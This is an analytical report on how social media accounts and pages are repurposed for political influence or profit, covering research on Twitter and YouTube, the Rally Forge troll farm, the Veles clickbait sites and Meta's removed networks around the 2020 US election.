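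The Spanish page Lucha por España ("Fight for Spain") has the clearest timeline. It began in 2013 as a page about free films. On 15 August 2017 its operator renamed it "Watch Movies", ten days later "Movies of Spain", and on 4 September "Fight for Spain". It then published mainly far-right material until Facebook removed it, with 122,727 followers, five days before the Spanish election of April 2019. The harmless renames began only three weeks before the political one, and nobody could have guessed the page's political turn from the name "Movies of Spain". The political name appeared almost twenty months before the election, so Facebook had plenty of time to act on it, though only after the page had changed.

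One Polish page changed its name from an insult to "I am Polish – White and Red", after the colours of the flag, and finally to "Loan via the Internet". Avaaz found it spreading fake news. A page can evidently combine patriotism, false stories and a name that advertises loans, so its name is a poor guide to its operators' motive. Avaaz could seldom tell whether a page had changed owners as well as names. Its investigators also started from pages that others suspected of disinformation or hate, so they had no reason to count renamed pages that stayed harmless.

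### A search through 446 million accounts

Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2020), in *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter*, looked for such changes on a far larger scale. They define misleading repurposing as a substantial change that gives an account a new identity or purpose and misleads the public about its past. The definition excludes Elon Musk's renaming of his account to "Lorde Edge", which was a joke, and the open transfer of @POTUS from one American president to the next. It also excludes hackers' renaming of Burger King's account after McDonald's, because the new profile text made the prank obvious. Changing a surname after marriage does not count either, because it does not give the account a new identity.

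The definition excludes some conversions to political use and includes changes that have nothing to do with politics, such as a page switching from cat videos to fitness tips. Elmas and colleagues excluded the recycled spam accounts of the Hong Kong campaign, because the operators had hardly tried to hide the accounts' past. They also excluded 43 Russian accounts whose fake personas kept their identities but took on political opinions. A student gave "Emily Hart" a red cap and views on deportation, and that account would be excluded for the same reason.

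To see how profiles changed, the researchers used the Internet Archive's collection of a random 1% of all tweets, which stores a copy of the author's profile with each tweet. The collection ran from September 2011 to June 2020 and contained 446 million user IDs. Of these accounts, 59 million (13.3%) had changed their screen name, the part after the @ sign, at least once. The researchers ignored the rest because every known case of repurposing involved such a change.

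The researchers then built two sets of labelled examples by hand. The "integrity" set came from accounts that Twitter had published as parts of state-sponsored operations. The archive held 38,426 of these, and 8,370 (21.8%) had changed their screen name. That is only about 1.6 times the share among all accounts in the archive, so renaming alone is a weak sign that an account belongs to a state operation. The "popular" set consisted of accounts with at least 5,000 followers that an early version of the researchers' software had flagged.

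Annotators compared the old and new profiles and judged whether each account now seemed to have a different owner or to have been substantially rebranded. In the integrity set, they classed 512 accounts as repurposed and 910 as not, and were unsure about 254. In the popular set, they classed 983 as repurposed and 375 as not, and left more than 1,100 undecided.

The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a score that is 0 when annotators agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The two expert annotators, from the research team, scored 0.80 on the integrity set and 0.66 on the popular set, which rose to 0.81 without the unsure cases. When a student joined as a third annotator, agreement on the popular set fell to 0.46, mostly because people were too quick to see repurposing in accounts that had all changed their names and descriptions. A volunteer monitoring team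 would probably have the same difficulty.

The first version of the software used only two rules, one for the account's name and one for its profile description. For each, it counted the single-character edits needed to turn the old text into the new one and divided by the length of the longer text, so that 0 means identical and 1 means entirely different. It flagged the account if the result exceeded 0.721 for the name and 0.742 for the description. This worked well on the integrity set but raised too many false alarms among popular accounts.

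The researchers noticed that honest users who reinvent themselves usually leave a trace of the past, such as an old screen name or email address, so that their followers can recognise them. Later versions of the software looked for such traces. The software flagged 106,548 of 1.57 million popular accounts active in early 2020, or about 7%, with 180,689 changes between them.

### Deletions, follow-back hashtags, followers and silence

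Elmas and colleagues compared 1,595 repurposed accounts with 1,385 that had changed their screen names for other reasons. Repurposed accounts were far more likely to have lost old tweets. They were also more likely to use hashtags such as #TeamFollowBack, which users post to promise that they will follow back anyone who follows them, or #FF ("Follow Friday"), which users post to recommend accounts to one another. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio for each trait.

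| Trait | Repurposed accounts | Other renamed accounts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost at least one tweet | 519 (32.5%) | 75 (5.4%) | 6.0 |
| Used #FF | 81 (5.1%) | 9 (0.6%) | 7.8 |
| Used #Follow | 50 (3.1%) | 5 (0.4%) | 8.7 |
| Used #TeamFollowBack | 36 (2.3%) | 7 (0.5%) | 4.5 |

The deletion figure is more reliable because it rests on more accounts. Allowing for chance, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 7.5. For the follow-back hashtag #FF, with only nine accounts in the comparison group, the range is about 4 to 15. Nineteen in twenty repurposed accounts had no recorded use of #FF, and two-thirds showed no sign of deletion, so the absence of either sign does little to rule out repurposing.

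Repurposed accounts averaged about twice as many followers before the change as the others did, with 14,007 against 6,579 in the integrity set and 327,431 against 139,237 in the popular set. These averages do not give a likelihood ratio, which requires the share of each group above a chosen follower count. The researchers also warn that the archive may be more likely to capture changes made by active, popular accounts.

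In the integrity set, dormancy was more common before repurposing. The researchers suggest that owners who have lost interest may sell their accounts, or that thieves may pick accounts whose owners will not notice. Popular accounts showed no such pattern, perhaps because an account with hundreds of thousands of followers is worth too much to leave idle. Dormancy is also hard to measure in a 1% sample of tweets. An account that tweets ten times a month appears about once in ten months, so it looks much the same as one that has stopped tweeting.

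A Saudi account with 90,000 followers was renamed @QtrGov and spread a rumour of a coup in Qatar, along with a fake video of gunfire. Elmas and colleagues found that its operator had earlier promised to follow people back and shared only Islamic quotations, perhaps to attract a religious audience. The old tweets were gone by the time the rumour spread.

Operators can also delete tweets at the end of a campaign. Several fake accounts attacked far-right French politicians. Their operators then deleted every tweet and presented the accounts as some kind of artificial neural network company. A monitor who noticed this deletion would have seen a cover-up after the propaganda had ended.

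### Limits of the ratios

The ratios are hard to apply to political conversion because of the comparison group. It contains only accounts that had changed their screen names, so the ratios are of little use for judging an ordinary account that has kept its own. Most of the group came from the integrity set, accounts that Twitter had already tied to state operations. The "others" therefore include accounts that a government had run from the first day and only renamed, while the repurposed group includes accounts that went from one harmless hobby to another. The ratio of 6 for deletion measures how much more often repurposed accounts lose tweets than other renamed accounts do. The figure for networks that turn political could be higher or lower.

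The labels add up to 1,495 repurposed accounts and 1,285 others, exactly 100 fewer in each group than the totals used in the comparisons. The researchers had double-checked 100 accounts of each kind and may have counted them twice. The deletion ratio is 5.9 with the smaller totals, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

Timing is a bigger problem. The researchers compared the last stored profile under the old name with the first under the new name, so if the tweet count fell in between, the deletion could have happened before, during or shortly after the renaming. The paper also does not specify whether the accounts used the follow-back hashtags before or after the change. In the Turkish and @QtrGov cases, the follow-back growth clearly came before the renaming. A monitor would have to watch live accounts to learn how often deletion also comes before renaming.

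The 1% sample also affects the numbers. If an account used #FF ten times, the archive had about a one in ten chance of catching it. That chance was probably higher for repurposed accounts, because the archive also stores tweets that other people retweet, and repurposed accounts had more followers and so probably more retweets. The ratios for hashtags may therefore be too high. Deletions are likely to be undercounted, since an owner who deleted fifty tweets and posted sixty new ones would appear to have deleted nothing.

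A more serious weakness is that the software behind the figure of 106,548 accounts often flags accounts that were never repurposed. When Elmas and colleagues tested several versions on popular accounts, these correctly flagged 82% to 93% of the repurposed accounts but wrongly flagged 35% to 55% of the others. A repurposed account was therefore only 1.7 to 2.5 times as likely to be flagged as one that had not been repurposed. About nine in ten flags were still correct, but largely because more than four-fifths of the labelled test accounts were repurposed. The test cases were difficult because every account had already passed the two rules for names and descriptions, and the software would presumably do better on trivial renames. Elmas and colleagues advise that an expert should check every flag.

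Later suspensions and deletions do not settle whether the flagged accounts were inauthentic. By May 2022 Twitter had suspended 20.7% of them, and another 7.3% had been deleted. In the published version of the paper, Elmas and colleagues (2023) take the combined 28% as confirmation that the accounts were inauthentic. But people also delete accounts for ordinary reasons, and the researchers give no removal rate for similar accounts that the software did not flag.

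### Repurposed channels on YouTube

The same approach works on any platform where an outsider can store profiles and recognise an account after it changes its name, such as YouTube, where every channel has a permanent ID. In *Chameleon Channels*, Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025) recorded about 1.4 million channels around the turn of the year and again in March 2025. In that time 10,200 changed their handles, and an AI model compared the old and new profiles to decide which had taken on an unrelated identity. After checking a tenth of the model's answers by hand, the researchers estimated that about 0.25% of all channels had been repurposed in three months, or roughly a third of those that changed their handles.

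They also followed 4,641 channels for sale on Fameswap, a large marketplace for social media accounts, between October 2024 and March 2025. Of these, 1,024 were repurposed, with a combined 193 million subscribers. The median time from the sale listing to the new handle was 28.5 days, although some channels took more than 200, so someone watching the marketplace has about a month's notice that a channel may change its identity. The type of channel did not predict what the buyer would post. Cooking and motivational channels were among those that later carried politics, news, religion or financial schemes.

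Subscribers seldom objected. On average, repurposed channels gained subscribers after the change, and YouTube removed them no more often than the other channels on sale. Elmas and colleagues found that the Turkish account had kept 34,000 of its 40,000 or so followers in 2022. An exception was an account in Paraguay that more than 22,000 people had followed for news of vaccination sites. In 2022, about a year before a presidential election, it became affiliated with the ruling party. Followers complained, newspapers reported it, and the owners removed the account within days. People may notice more readily when an official service turns partisan than when a joke page does.

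For forecasting, the most important result is that repurposed channels were about as likely to carry political content as channels that had kept their identity. Such content appeared in 21.7% of the repurposed Fameswap channels, 17.1% of the other repurposed channels and 18.7% of the comparison group. The likelihood ratios were about 1.2 and 0.9, and neither difference was statistically significant. Cuevas and colleagues stress that 53% of the repurposed Fameswap channels carried "policy-sensitive" content, but that category also includes gambling, cryptocurrency and religion. The comparison is good evidence against treating a change of identity in itself as a political warning sign, at least on YouTube.

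News content was somewhat more common among repurposed channels, and influence operations often use channels that imitate news programmes. One channel with 1.19 million subscribers, which had posted mostly AI-made videos of entertaining facts, became a news channel covering Russia and Ukraine. The researchers did not try to establish who ran such channels, so this one's owner may have been seeking advertising money.

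AI-generated material appeared in 11.2% of the repurposed Fameswap channels and 6.6% of the other repurposed channels, against 2.2% of the comparison group. The researchers suspect that buyers use AI to fill a channel cheaply once they own it. If so, the material would appear too late to serve as a warning. The researchers relied on creators to disclose AI use, which deceptive operators have little reason to do.

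The YouTube data offer some support for treating dormancy as a warning sign. Outside Fameswap, repurposed channels had averaged 120 days between videos, compared with 72 in the comparison group. On Fameswap, the average was 18 days, probably because sellers keep their channels active. Cuevas and colleagues could not measure deletion properly because they observed most channels only twice.

Mazza, Cola and Tesconi (2022), in *Ready-to-(ab)use*, tracked more than 60,000 fake Twitter accounts on sale in an underground market between June 2019 and July 2021. Only 23,579 of them tweeted in 2020. Among these the researchers found four coordinated campaigns, one of which tried to influence political debate in Buenos Aires. Others pushed cryptocurrency scams and counterfeit goods. Political buyers use this market alongside many fraudsters.

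### Name changes on X since 2025

Twitter, now X, long gave users no record of an account's earlier names. In November 2025 it introduced an "About this account" panel. According to Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025), the panel shows when an account joined, its country and its username changes. ARY News' *X rolls out 'About This Account' feature to users' profiles* specifies that it gives the number of changes and the date of the latest. Anyone can now check in seconds whether an account has changed its username, one of the most basic signs of repurposing. But repeating Elmas and colleagues' comparison requires the old name and description, so an analyst would still have to store profiles in advance.

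X's country label can reveal that an account's operator is far from its supposed home. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *A new X update is pulling back the curtain on MAGA influencers*, reported that X placed an Ivanka Trump fan account with more than a million followers in Nigeria, and another pro-Trump account with more than 400,000 in eastern Europe. There was no evidence that a foreign state was behind them. Some labels were wrong. The American YouTuber Hank Green appeared to be in Japan, and a VPN, which disguises a user's location, can also cause a false label.

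A newer method looks for changes in an account's behavior and does not depend on its name. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) turned each Twitter account's history into two strings of symbols, one for actions such as posting, replying and pausing, and one for the format of each post. They cut the strings into short segments and measured how much each segment differed from everything before it. Genuine users changed moderately, while bots tended to change either very little or drastically. Accounts in the same state campaign changed in similar ways.

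In principle, this method could catch an account whose operator keeps the old name and face while changing what it does. But the symbols record whether a post contains text, a link, a hashtag or a picture, not what it is about. If an operator replaced links to diet pills with links to political stories and kept posting at the same pace, the strings would look the same. For some campaigns, including one in Uganda, the state-linked accounts differed little from ordinary ones. The researchers tested the method on completed records, all from before Twitter became X, so they did not measure how early it could detect manipulation.

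Human Rights Watch objects that X's panel endangers journalists and activists who have fled their countries and depend on anonymity. These people also have good reasons to rename an account and delete its history, which would make their accounts look much like the ones Elmas and colleagues set out to find.

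## Rally Forge: one firm's fake people, from hunting to elections

Rally Forge, a social media consultancy in Arizona, made its own fake people rather than buying or renaming other people's accounts, and gave them new opinions when the work changed. In October 2020 Facebook banned the firm and linked its accounts to two clients, the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA and a pro-hunting nonprofit called Inclusive Conservation Group. The final takedown covered 202 Facebook accounts, 54 Pages and 76 Instagram accounts, according to *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* by Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy.

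Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reply-Guys Go Hunting* (2020) is the fullest history of the network and is based on data from Facebook. The researchers also found 37 related Twitter accounts, whose dated tweets supply much of the chronology. These were only some of the firm's Twitter accounts, since Twitter suspended 262 on the day Facebook announced the ban and had removed several hundred the month before.

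### The accounts' work from 2018 to 2020

The earliest fake accounts on Facebook and Twitter date from 5 July 2018, four months before the US midterm elections. The Twitter accounts began by retweeting right-wing posts, and ten days later some were posting as left-wingers. @RaulJimenez2020, the account that tweeted most, supported democratic socialism and used the hashtag #AbolishTheSecond, a call to repeal the constitutional right to bear arms. @tom_chandler_, created a week later, introduced himself as conservative, Christian and a fan of the restaurant chain Chili's.

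The Facebook profiles carelessly reused the same images. Two profiles listing Ames, Iowa, as home posted the same "Move On for Bernie" cover photo on 9 and 12 July. Two others, supposedly in Michigan and Pennsylvania, added the same anti-Trump picture on 23 and 24 July. Four more, with hometowns as far apart as Pennsylvania and Texas, used the same landscape photo with the photographer's watermark still on it.

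The fake people mostly commented on other people's posts. Of their 8,275 tweets, 7,173 were replies, and only 1,439 accounts followed any of the 37 fake ones. A reply to a newspaper or a famous politician can reach that account's audience, so the firm did not need the ready-made followers that buyers in Turkey and Spain had paid for. The comments drew little response, but the network's own posts reached 13.4 million Facebook users, more than any of the other 48 networks that Appel and colleagues studied.

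On 10 December 2018, five weeks after the midterms, all the Twitter accounts went silent for 211 days. On 9 July 2019 the operators created more fake accounts, and many of the old ones came back to defend trophy hunting. @RaulJimenez2020, which had opposed guns, commented almost exclusively on trophy hunting, wolves and African hunting policy. @tom_chandler_, which had never mentioned hunting before, made the same switch. The researchers suggest that the firm used both personas to make hunting look popular on the left and the right. The operators left many of the old political posts up, so a search for deleted tweets, the most reliable sign in Elmas and colleagues' comparison, could easily have missed these accounts.

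The first Instagram accounts appeared on 2 August. On 5 August the operators created fifteen more, often minutes apart, and within ten days the total had reached 34.

Inclusive Conservation Group paid for the hunting messages. Jared Kukura, a freelance writer on wildlife conservation, reports in Daily Kos' *Exposing a 2 million pro MAGA anti leftist wildlife conservation disinformation campaign* (2023) that the group's tax records show more than $2 million in income, mostly from two American hunting charities. Kukura also published what appears to be the group's application for a $264,000 grant, dated to July 2019, the month the accounts came back. It describes "information operations" carried out "under the banner of irregular warfare". The Stanford Internet Observatory could not verify the document, but two Pages named in it were in Facebook's data. The new accounts may have been part of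 the work the group was raising money for.

The application also takes some credit for Botswana's change of policy on elephant hunting. The country's president did share the group's content, but he lifted the hunting ban in May 2019, before the Twitter accounts posted anything about hunting.

The first profiles with AI-generated faces appeared on Facebook on 11 June 2020, on Twitter the next day and on Instagram on 15 June. Gleicher says the network returned to election topics that month. A Washington Post story, which ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *Facebook bans marketing firm running troll farm for pro Trump youth group* (2020), reported that teenagers, some of them minors, copied messages from a shared online document that summer and posted them from invented profiles as well as their own. They earned bonuses if the posts attracted more engagement. The messages praised Donald Trump,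 played down the coronavirus and cast doubt on postal voting.

### What the clients said

Turning Point Action, the affiliate that paid for the 2020 campaign, rejected the label "troll farm". Its field director, Austin Smith, called the work "sincere political activism conducted by real people" and said the pandemic had limited the group's usual events. His description is partly fair, since several accounts bore the names of real Arizona students, who may well have believed what they posted, and Stanford's researchers judged most of the content fairly standard advocacy. But other accounts used invented names and computer-generated faces, which sincere supporters would not need. Facebook took no action against Turning Point USA because it could not determine how much the group's leaders knew about the fake accounts.

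Safari Club International (2022), whose sister foundation was one of Inclusive Conservation Group's main funders, also blamed Rally Forge, saying that the firm used fake accounts without Safari Club's knowledge. The grant application, if genuine, offered the foundation messages that hid their source, including Safari Club's own words in "an African's voice". It did not mention fake personas, so the funders could have known that the campaign was deceptive without knowing that the firm used them.

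Stanford's *Analysis of an October 2020 Facebook Takedown* notes that hiring an agency can give a client plausible deniability. It also lets the client survive a takedown, because a client that keeps its own accounts can hire another firm to do the same work. Philip Howard of Oxford warned at the time that others would try the same thing if exposure had no consequences.

### Politics, then hunting, then politics again

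Rally Forge's fake accounts started with an election, before they posted as hunting enthusiasts in the autumn of 2019 and as election campaigners a year later. Someone who saw them only at those last two points could have mistaken them for a commercial network turning political. The firm had done political work even earlier. In 2016 it ran a pro-Trump meme campaign on a Facebook page called "I Love My Country", paid for with more than $300,000 from a political committee that its president, Jake Hoffman, also ran. Its hunting work began the same year. On 7 July 2016 Hoffman registered the web addresses of both Rally Forge and Let Africa Live, one of the two main hunting campaigns.

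The hunting work aimed to change laws and public opinion, not to sell goods, so the accounts carried political messages for clients throughout. The network included a few pages for online shops, but they were almost empty, and two of them posted identical pictures a day apart. Strictly speaking, then, the network never switched from commercial to political work. For an election monitor, the change worth predicting was the accounts' return to election topics in June 2020.

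The firm's client list was a better guide to the accounts' return to politics than their earlier posts. After the midterms, the firm still had a hunting client, and the accounts took up hunting. By early October 2020, Turning Point Action had paid the firm $221,349, and the accounts were posting in support of Trump. An analyst who had read only @RaulJimenez2020's early tweets would have expected more posts promoting socialism. The left-leaning personas of 2018 fit this pattern less well, because neither Facebook nor Stanford identified who, if anyone, had ordered them.

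Some of Rally Forge's client list was public. Campaign finance records show payments to the firm from Turning Point Action, Hoffman's committee and a committee supporting Kelli Ward, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Arizona in 2016 and 2018. The hunting connection was harder to find. Kukura read the nonprofit's tax documents and still does not appear to have known in 2020 that Rally Forge was involved. Plenty of consultancies work for conservative candidates or hunting groups without creating fake people, so a client list helps predict what fake accounts will say next only after someone has established that the firm runs them.

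### Who could have seen the signs

The table lists the main signs with their dates, mostly from the Stanford Internet Observatory's chronology. The last column shows the number of days to the 6 November 2018 midterms for the shared cover photo, and to the 3 November 2020 presidential election for everything later.

| Date | Sign | Who could have seen it at the time | Days to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
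| 12 July 2018 | Two Facebook profiles share a cover photo | Facebook, or anyone who compared the two | 117 |
| 10 December 2018 | All the Twitter accounts then in use stop | Twitter, or anyone who had already listed them | 694 |
| 9 July 2019 | Accounts return to defend hunting | Anyone who read an account's older tweets | 483 |
| 5 August 2019 | Fifteen Instagram accounts created, many minutes apart | Instagram; outsiders only indirectly | 456 |
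| 11 June 2020 | First AI-generated faces | Facebook, or anyone who checked a suspicious picture | 145 |
| 15 September 2020 | The Washington Post exposes the campaign | Everyone | 49 |

The AI-generated faces appeared 96 days before the Post exposed the operation and 145 days before the vote. Outsiders could have recognised some of them as fake. The researchers ran a reverse image search on the profile picture of "Ricky Lee" and found the same face on a website that offers ready-made AI portraits. Other faces had misshapen ears, glasses or collars. When the researchers laid portraits over one another, the eyes lined up, as they tend to in faces from the same generator. Outsiders could run these checks only on profiles they already suspected, whereas Facebook could in principle have run them on every new account.

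The 145 days overstate how much the faces revealed about politics. An AI-generated face is good evidence that an account is fake, but not that it will discuss an election. Fake salespeople on LinkedIn have used such faces too, and this network had spent the previous year on hunting. The faces also appeared in the same month as the election messages, so they gave warning before the vote but little or no warning that the network was turning to politics.

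The silence of December 2018 came much earlier and revealed more about the operator. Dormancy alone usually means little. Meta (2026) described about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which it thinks the makers were storing so that they would be older when sold. The Rally Forge accounts were busy until an election was over, then all stopped on the same day. Real campaign volunteers also lose interest after a vote, but they are unlikely to all stop on the same day. The pattern pointed to one operator whose work followed the election calendar.

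The accounts were back within seven months, talking about wolves, although a forecaster who had noticed the pattern would naturally have expected them to stay quiet until the next campaign. On Facebook, according to Gleicher, the election work went largely dormant until June 2020 while the hunting work carried on. A monitor who counted only whether accounts were active would have missed this pause in the election work.

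The August 2019 batch of accounts is weaker evidence about elections, because it shows that the operators expected more work, and that work turned out to be about hunting. Outsiders could not easily look up when an Instagram account was created, so the researchers estimated the dates from the time stamps on profile photos. Instagram had the real dates and should have been able to easily find fifteen related accounts created in one day, many within minutes of each other.

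Facebook's automated systems caught most of the network's fake accounts, one at a time. Gleicher thinks this is why the operators changed their method in 2020 and began using "thinly veiled personas", duplicate accounts under slight variations of their owners' real names. A monitor looking for batches and AI portraits would have had trouble spotting these. In describing the case, Facebook gave no indication that the automatic removals led it to the firm. The investigation that identified the firm began after the Post's report.

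Kukura had already written about the hunting accounts in June 2020, on a conservation website called Wild Things Initiative. Kukura reported that Inclusive Conservation Group was behind a deceptive campaign, and that more than 80 suspicious accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram were helping it. Kukura had found them by reading the comments under the posts of Let Africa Live and its sister page, Proud American Hunter. Most had few followers, generic photos and no original posts, and they rarely did anything except comment on those two pages. On Twitter they replied to well-known accounts about wildlife, and Kruger National Park in South Africa retweeted three sets of their comments.

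Many of the accounts that Kukura flagged later appeared in the data that Facebook gave to Stanford. The Humane Society, an animal welfare group that opposes trophy hunting, credits Wild Things Initiative with raising the alarm first. Kukura says the platforms acted after a Post journalist picked up the story, while Gleicher mentions only the Post. Kukura flagged the accounts about three months before the newspaper did, but eleven months after they turned to hunting. The 37 Twitter accounts that Stanford studied stopped posting permanently on 29 June 2020. Their operators may have realised that someone had noticed them, but no source establishes that this was why the accounts stopped.

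Facebook was best placed to act in 2018. Just before that year's midterms, ProPublica's *A Mysterious Facebook Group Is Using Bernie Sanders' Image* described a page named America Progress Now, whose ads urged left-wing voters to choose Green Party candidates in seven races. Senator Sanders's office had asked Facebook to remove the ads, and Facebook replied that they broke no rules. According to Campaign Legal Center's *Fake Political Group Exploits Facebook Rules and Hides Spending from the FEC*, someone created the page in the last weeks of the campaign, and it went silent shortly after Election Day, the same timing as the fake Twitter accounts.

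The American public had no way of knowing who was responsible. Almost a year later, the Campaign Legal Center, a group that promotes transparency in election spending, could not tell whether the page belonged to a Green supporter, a party operative or a foreign government. It complained to the federal election regulator, which dismissed the case after a man said he alone was to blame. Common Dreams (2021), summarising an investigation by The Guardian, reported that soon after the vote Facebook's staff had already traced the page to Hoffman and two other men with ties to Turning Point USA. Facebook closed some of the men's other accounts but found that Rally Forge had broken no rules.

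Facebook therefore knew, nearly two years before the presidential election, that this firm's president had helped run a fake left-wing group during a campaign. This was a more specific warning than any batch of accounts or AI portrait because it identified the operator. Sophie Zhang, a former employee who worked on the investigation, later wondered whether Rally Forge would have gone on to run a troll farm if Facebook had deterred it in 2018. According to Techdirt, Facebook told The Guardian that it had since strengthened its rules on election interference and political advertising. Facebook announced the firm's ban 26 days before the 2020 vote.

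## Networks that used politics to make money in the 2020 US election

Rally Forge's accounts posted for paying clients. Most of the other networks that Meta caught around the 2020 US election used politics to attract clicks and earn advertising money. People in Veles, North Macedonia, had made this business famous in 2016.

### From health tips and cars to American politics

Websites in Veles published viral articles about healthy food, supplements, muscle cars and motorbikes for years before 2016. The town's first site about US politics belonged to Trajche Arsov, a media lawyer, and his unemployed brother, according to *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* (2018), a joint investigation led by OCCRP, a network of crime reporters. The brothers had briefly tried a car site and found that politics did better. They registered USAPoliticsToday.com on 23 September 2015, 412 days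 before the presidential election. Friends who heard about their income started political sites of their own.

Arsov tried liberal articles too, but conservative ones were more profitable. He told the reporters that there were ten liberal Facebook groups for every hundred conservative ones, and that his profiles lasted longer in the conservative groups. He did have political views. He called himself a libertarian, admired two Republican senators, and published more than 700 articles by the co-founder of an American conservative site and that man's brother. But someone whose main aim was to elect Donald Trump would hardly have tried liberal articles as well, so his main motive was probably profit.

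Hughes and Waismel-Manor trace the industry instead to the teacher Mirko Ceselkoski, who began training people in Veles in 2011. In both accounts, operators left other subjects for politics because it paid better. The accounts also differ over Russia. Hughes and Waismel-Manor say the reporters' investigation found links to a Russian nationalist. The reporters wrote that an employee of Russia's Internet Research Agency had been in the country three months before Arsov registered his site, and that they found no evidence connecting her to the site.

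One young site owner told NBC News, in a story carried by NBC Bay Area, that he had earned at least $60,000 in six months.

Ceselkoski's course hardly mentions politics. Students choose a popular subject and narrow it to a niche, such as one breed of dog or one politician. They watch ten competing pages every day and spend up to $10 a day testing advertisements against each other. To reach Trump supporters, Ceselkoski recommended targeting veterans and their families. Waismel-Manor, quoted in the University of Haifa's *The Recipe for Fake News* (2020), said the same tools would work for wonder cures, gossip or a political candidate.

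The course also advises operators to set up a page months in advance, fill it with relevant material until readers trust it, and only then publish more outrageous stories. Ceselkoski put the best mixture at 80% truth and 20% falsehood. A careful influence operation might prepare the same way, so months of harmless posts to a narrow audience followed by inflammatory political ones are not evidence that a state or client is behind a page.

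Operators could also use a political audience to sell something else. In *The Kumanovo Connection*, Burger and Schenk (2019) followed Macedonian spammers who posted in American political groups under invented names. In December 2018, in a Facebook group for fans of a pro-Trump television host, a supposed US soldier called "Jony Smith" linked to a false story that Prince Philip had ordered the murder of Princess Diana. Meta.mk's *From Veles with clicks* later reported that half of a newly discovered set of fake pages aimed at American patriots came from Veles. By then the operators were also looking for stories about veterans and collectable cards that would supposedly be worth millions.

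### The 49 networks in Meta's records

Appel and colleagues studied 49 networks that Meta removed between 26 June 2020 and 3 November 2021. Meta classed 13 of them as coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) and the other 36 as financially motivated (FMOs). Eleven of the 36 came from North Macedonia. The study measures what the networks did and whom they reached between 26 June 2020 and 15 February 2021. It was part of a project in which Meta and outside academics examined Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election. Meta paid the costs and supplied the data, while three of the academics had the final say over the text.

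Earlier researchers mostly had to guess who saw such posts by looking at who followed the accounts. Meta's logs record each time a post appears on a screen. Facebook counts a view after a post has been on screen for a quarter of a second, so the figures include people who scrolled past without reading.

At least 37 million Facebook users in the United States, 15% of the adults active there, saw something from these networks, as did about 3 million Instagram users. On Facebook, the financial networks reached 27.7 million people and the political ones 15.3 million, so about 6 million saw posts from both. On Instagram, the political networks reached 2.9 million people and the financial ones fewer than 35,000. One network from Mexico and Venezuela reached nearly all of the Instagram audience.

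Politics and social issues made up 65% of the political networks' own posts on Facebook and 32% of the financial networks' posts. On Instagram, the share was higher for the financial networks (24%) than for the political ones (18%).

Three networks, Rally Forge and two from Kosovo, reached more than 70% of all the people affected. They succeeded because ordinary users reshared their posts. Rally Forge's own accounts reached 1.3 million people, and other people's reshares carried its posts to 13 million. The table lists the seven networks with the largest Facebook audiences and the topics that Appel and colleagues counted across the networks' posts and other users' reshares.

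| Network | Meta's label | Facebook users reached | Two most frequent topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rally Forge, United States | Political | 13.4 million | Politics; social issues |
| Kosovo, comedy Page | Financial | 10.5 million | Children and parenting; food and drink |
| Kosovo, second group | Financial | 9.7 million | Religion; children and parenting |
| North Macedonia, 154 accounts | Financial | 5.0 million | Politics; children and parenting |
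| Italy, 366 accounts | Financial | 3.3 million | Politics; crime and tragedy |
| Pakistan, 676 accounts | Financial | 2.4 million | Politics; TV and films |
| Truthmedia, a dozen countries | Political | 2.0 million | Politics; social issues |

The people in these large audiences saw very little of the networks' content. Appel and colleagues also had data on volunteers who had agreed to share their Facebook activity. Among volunteers who saw anything from the 49 networks in the 41 days before the election, posts from the networks made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they viewed. For the most exposed 1%, the share was about 3%. The volunteers were not a representative sample of Facebook users, but the full logs also suggest light exposure. Viewers saw an average of fewer than five posts in almost eight months, and most saw fewer than the average.

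### The stolen comedy page

The group from Kosovo with the second-largest audience had only six fake accounts and one Facebook Page. The Page belonged to a comedy outlet until the group took it over. From late June to 20 October 2020 the group used it to post memes and links to websites that copied articles from Fox News. Its 771 posts drew 40 million views from American adults, who reshared them about 144,000 times. Meta removed the network two weeks before the vote.

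Counting reshares, only 10% of the network's posts were about politics, while 63% were about children and parenting and 20% about food and drink. Trump appeared in 1,299 posts and Joe Biden in 338. The group seems to have kept an audience that liked jokes and added some politics during the election.

Some followers commented that someone had hacked the Page. Meta or an outside monitor could have read those comments while the network was still running. They were a good sign that the Page had changed hands, in this case to an owner who wanted clicks. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much warning the comments gave, because the study's data begin on 26 June and the Page may have been stolen earlier.

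### What the other networks posted about

The comedy Page is the clearest change of subject in the study. The study seldom describes what the other networks did before the summer of 2020, but several were plainly mixing politics with other content.

One North Macedonian group invented American personas and Pages about US civic issues, and posted links to political articles copied from American outlets. Appel and colleagues counted the group's posts and reshares by topic and found 7,548 about animals and pets, but only three that Meta's software classed as civic. These totals aren't enough to tell whether the animal posts kept people interested between political links or the group started as a pet network.

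A network in Armenia aimed mainly at Ukraine and also posted for Americans. Its operators seem to have added an American audience while keeping their Ukrainian one, so this resembles an audience pivot but is not a complete one. Accounts in Bangladesh advertised live streams of a second Trump inauguration and sent people to a site that asked them to pay for a streaming service that apparently did not exist. Meta still had only a few of these accounts' posts, mostly about sport, perhaps because the same trick works with football matches.

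Among the political networks, Fazze, a network from Russia, looked the least political. Meta's software classed 25 of its about 2,600 Facebook posts as civic. The most common subjects of those posts were sport, television and relationships. But on Instagram, its three most common hashtags all attacked AstraZeneca, the maker of a Covid-19 vaccine. A monitor who measured only the share of political posts would have judged Fazze less political than most of the clickbait farms.

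### How little a turn to politics reveals

Suppose an analyst knows that a network is one of the 49 but not whether its motive is political or financial. Before the analyst sees any posts, the chance that it is political is 13 in 49, or 27%. The analyst then sees one Facebook post, and it is about politics. Such posts were about twice as common among the political networks (65% against 32%), so the odds that the network is political roughly double, from 13 to 36 up to 26 to 36. That is a probability of 42%, so the network is still more likely to be run for money.

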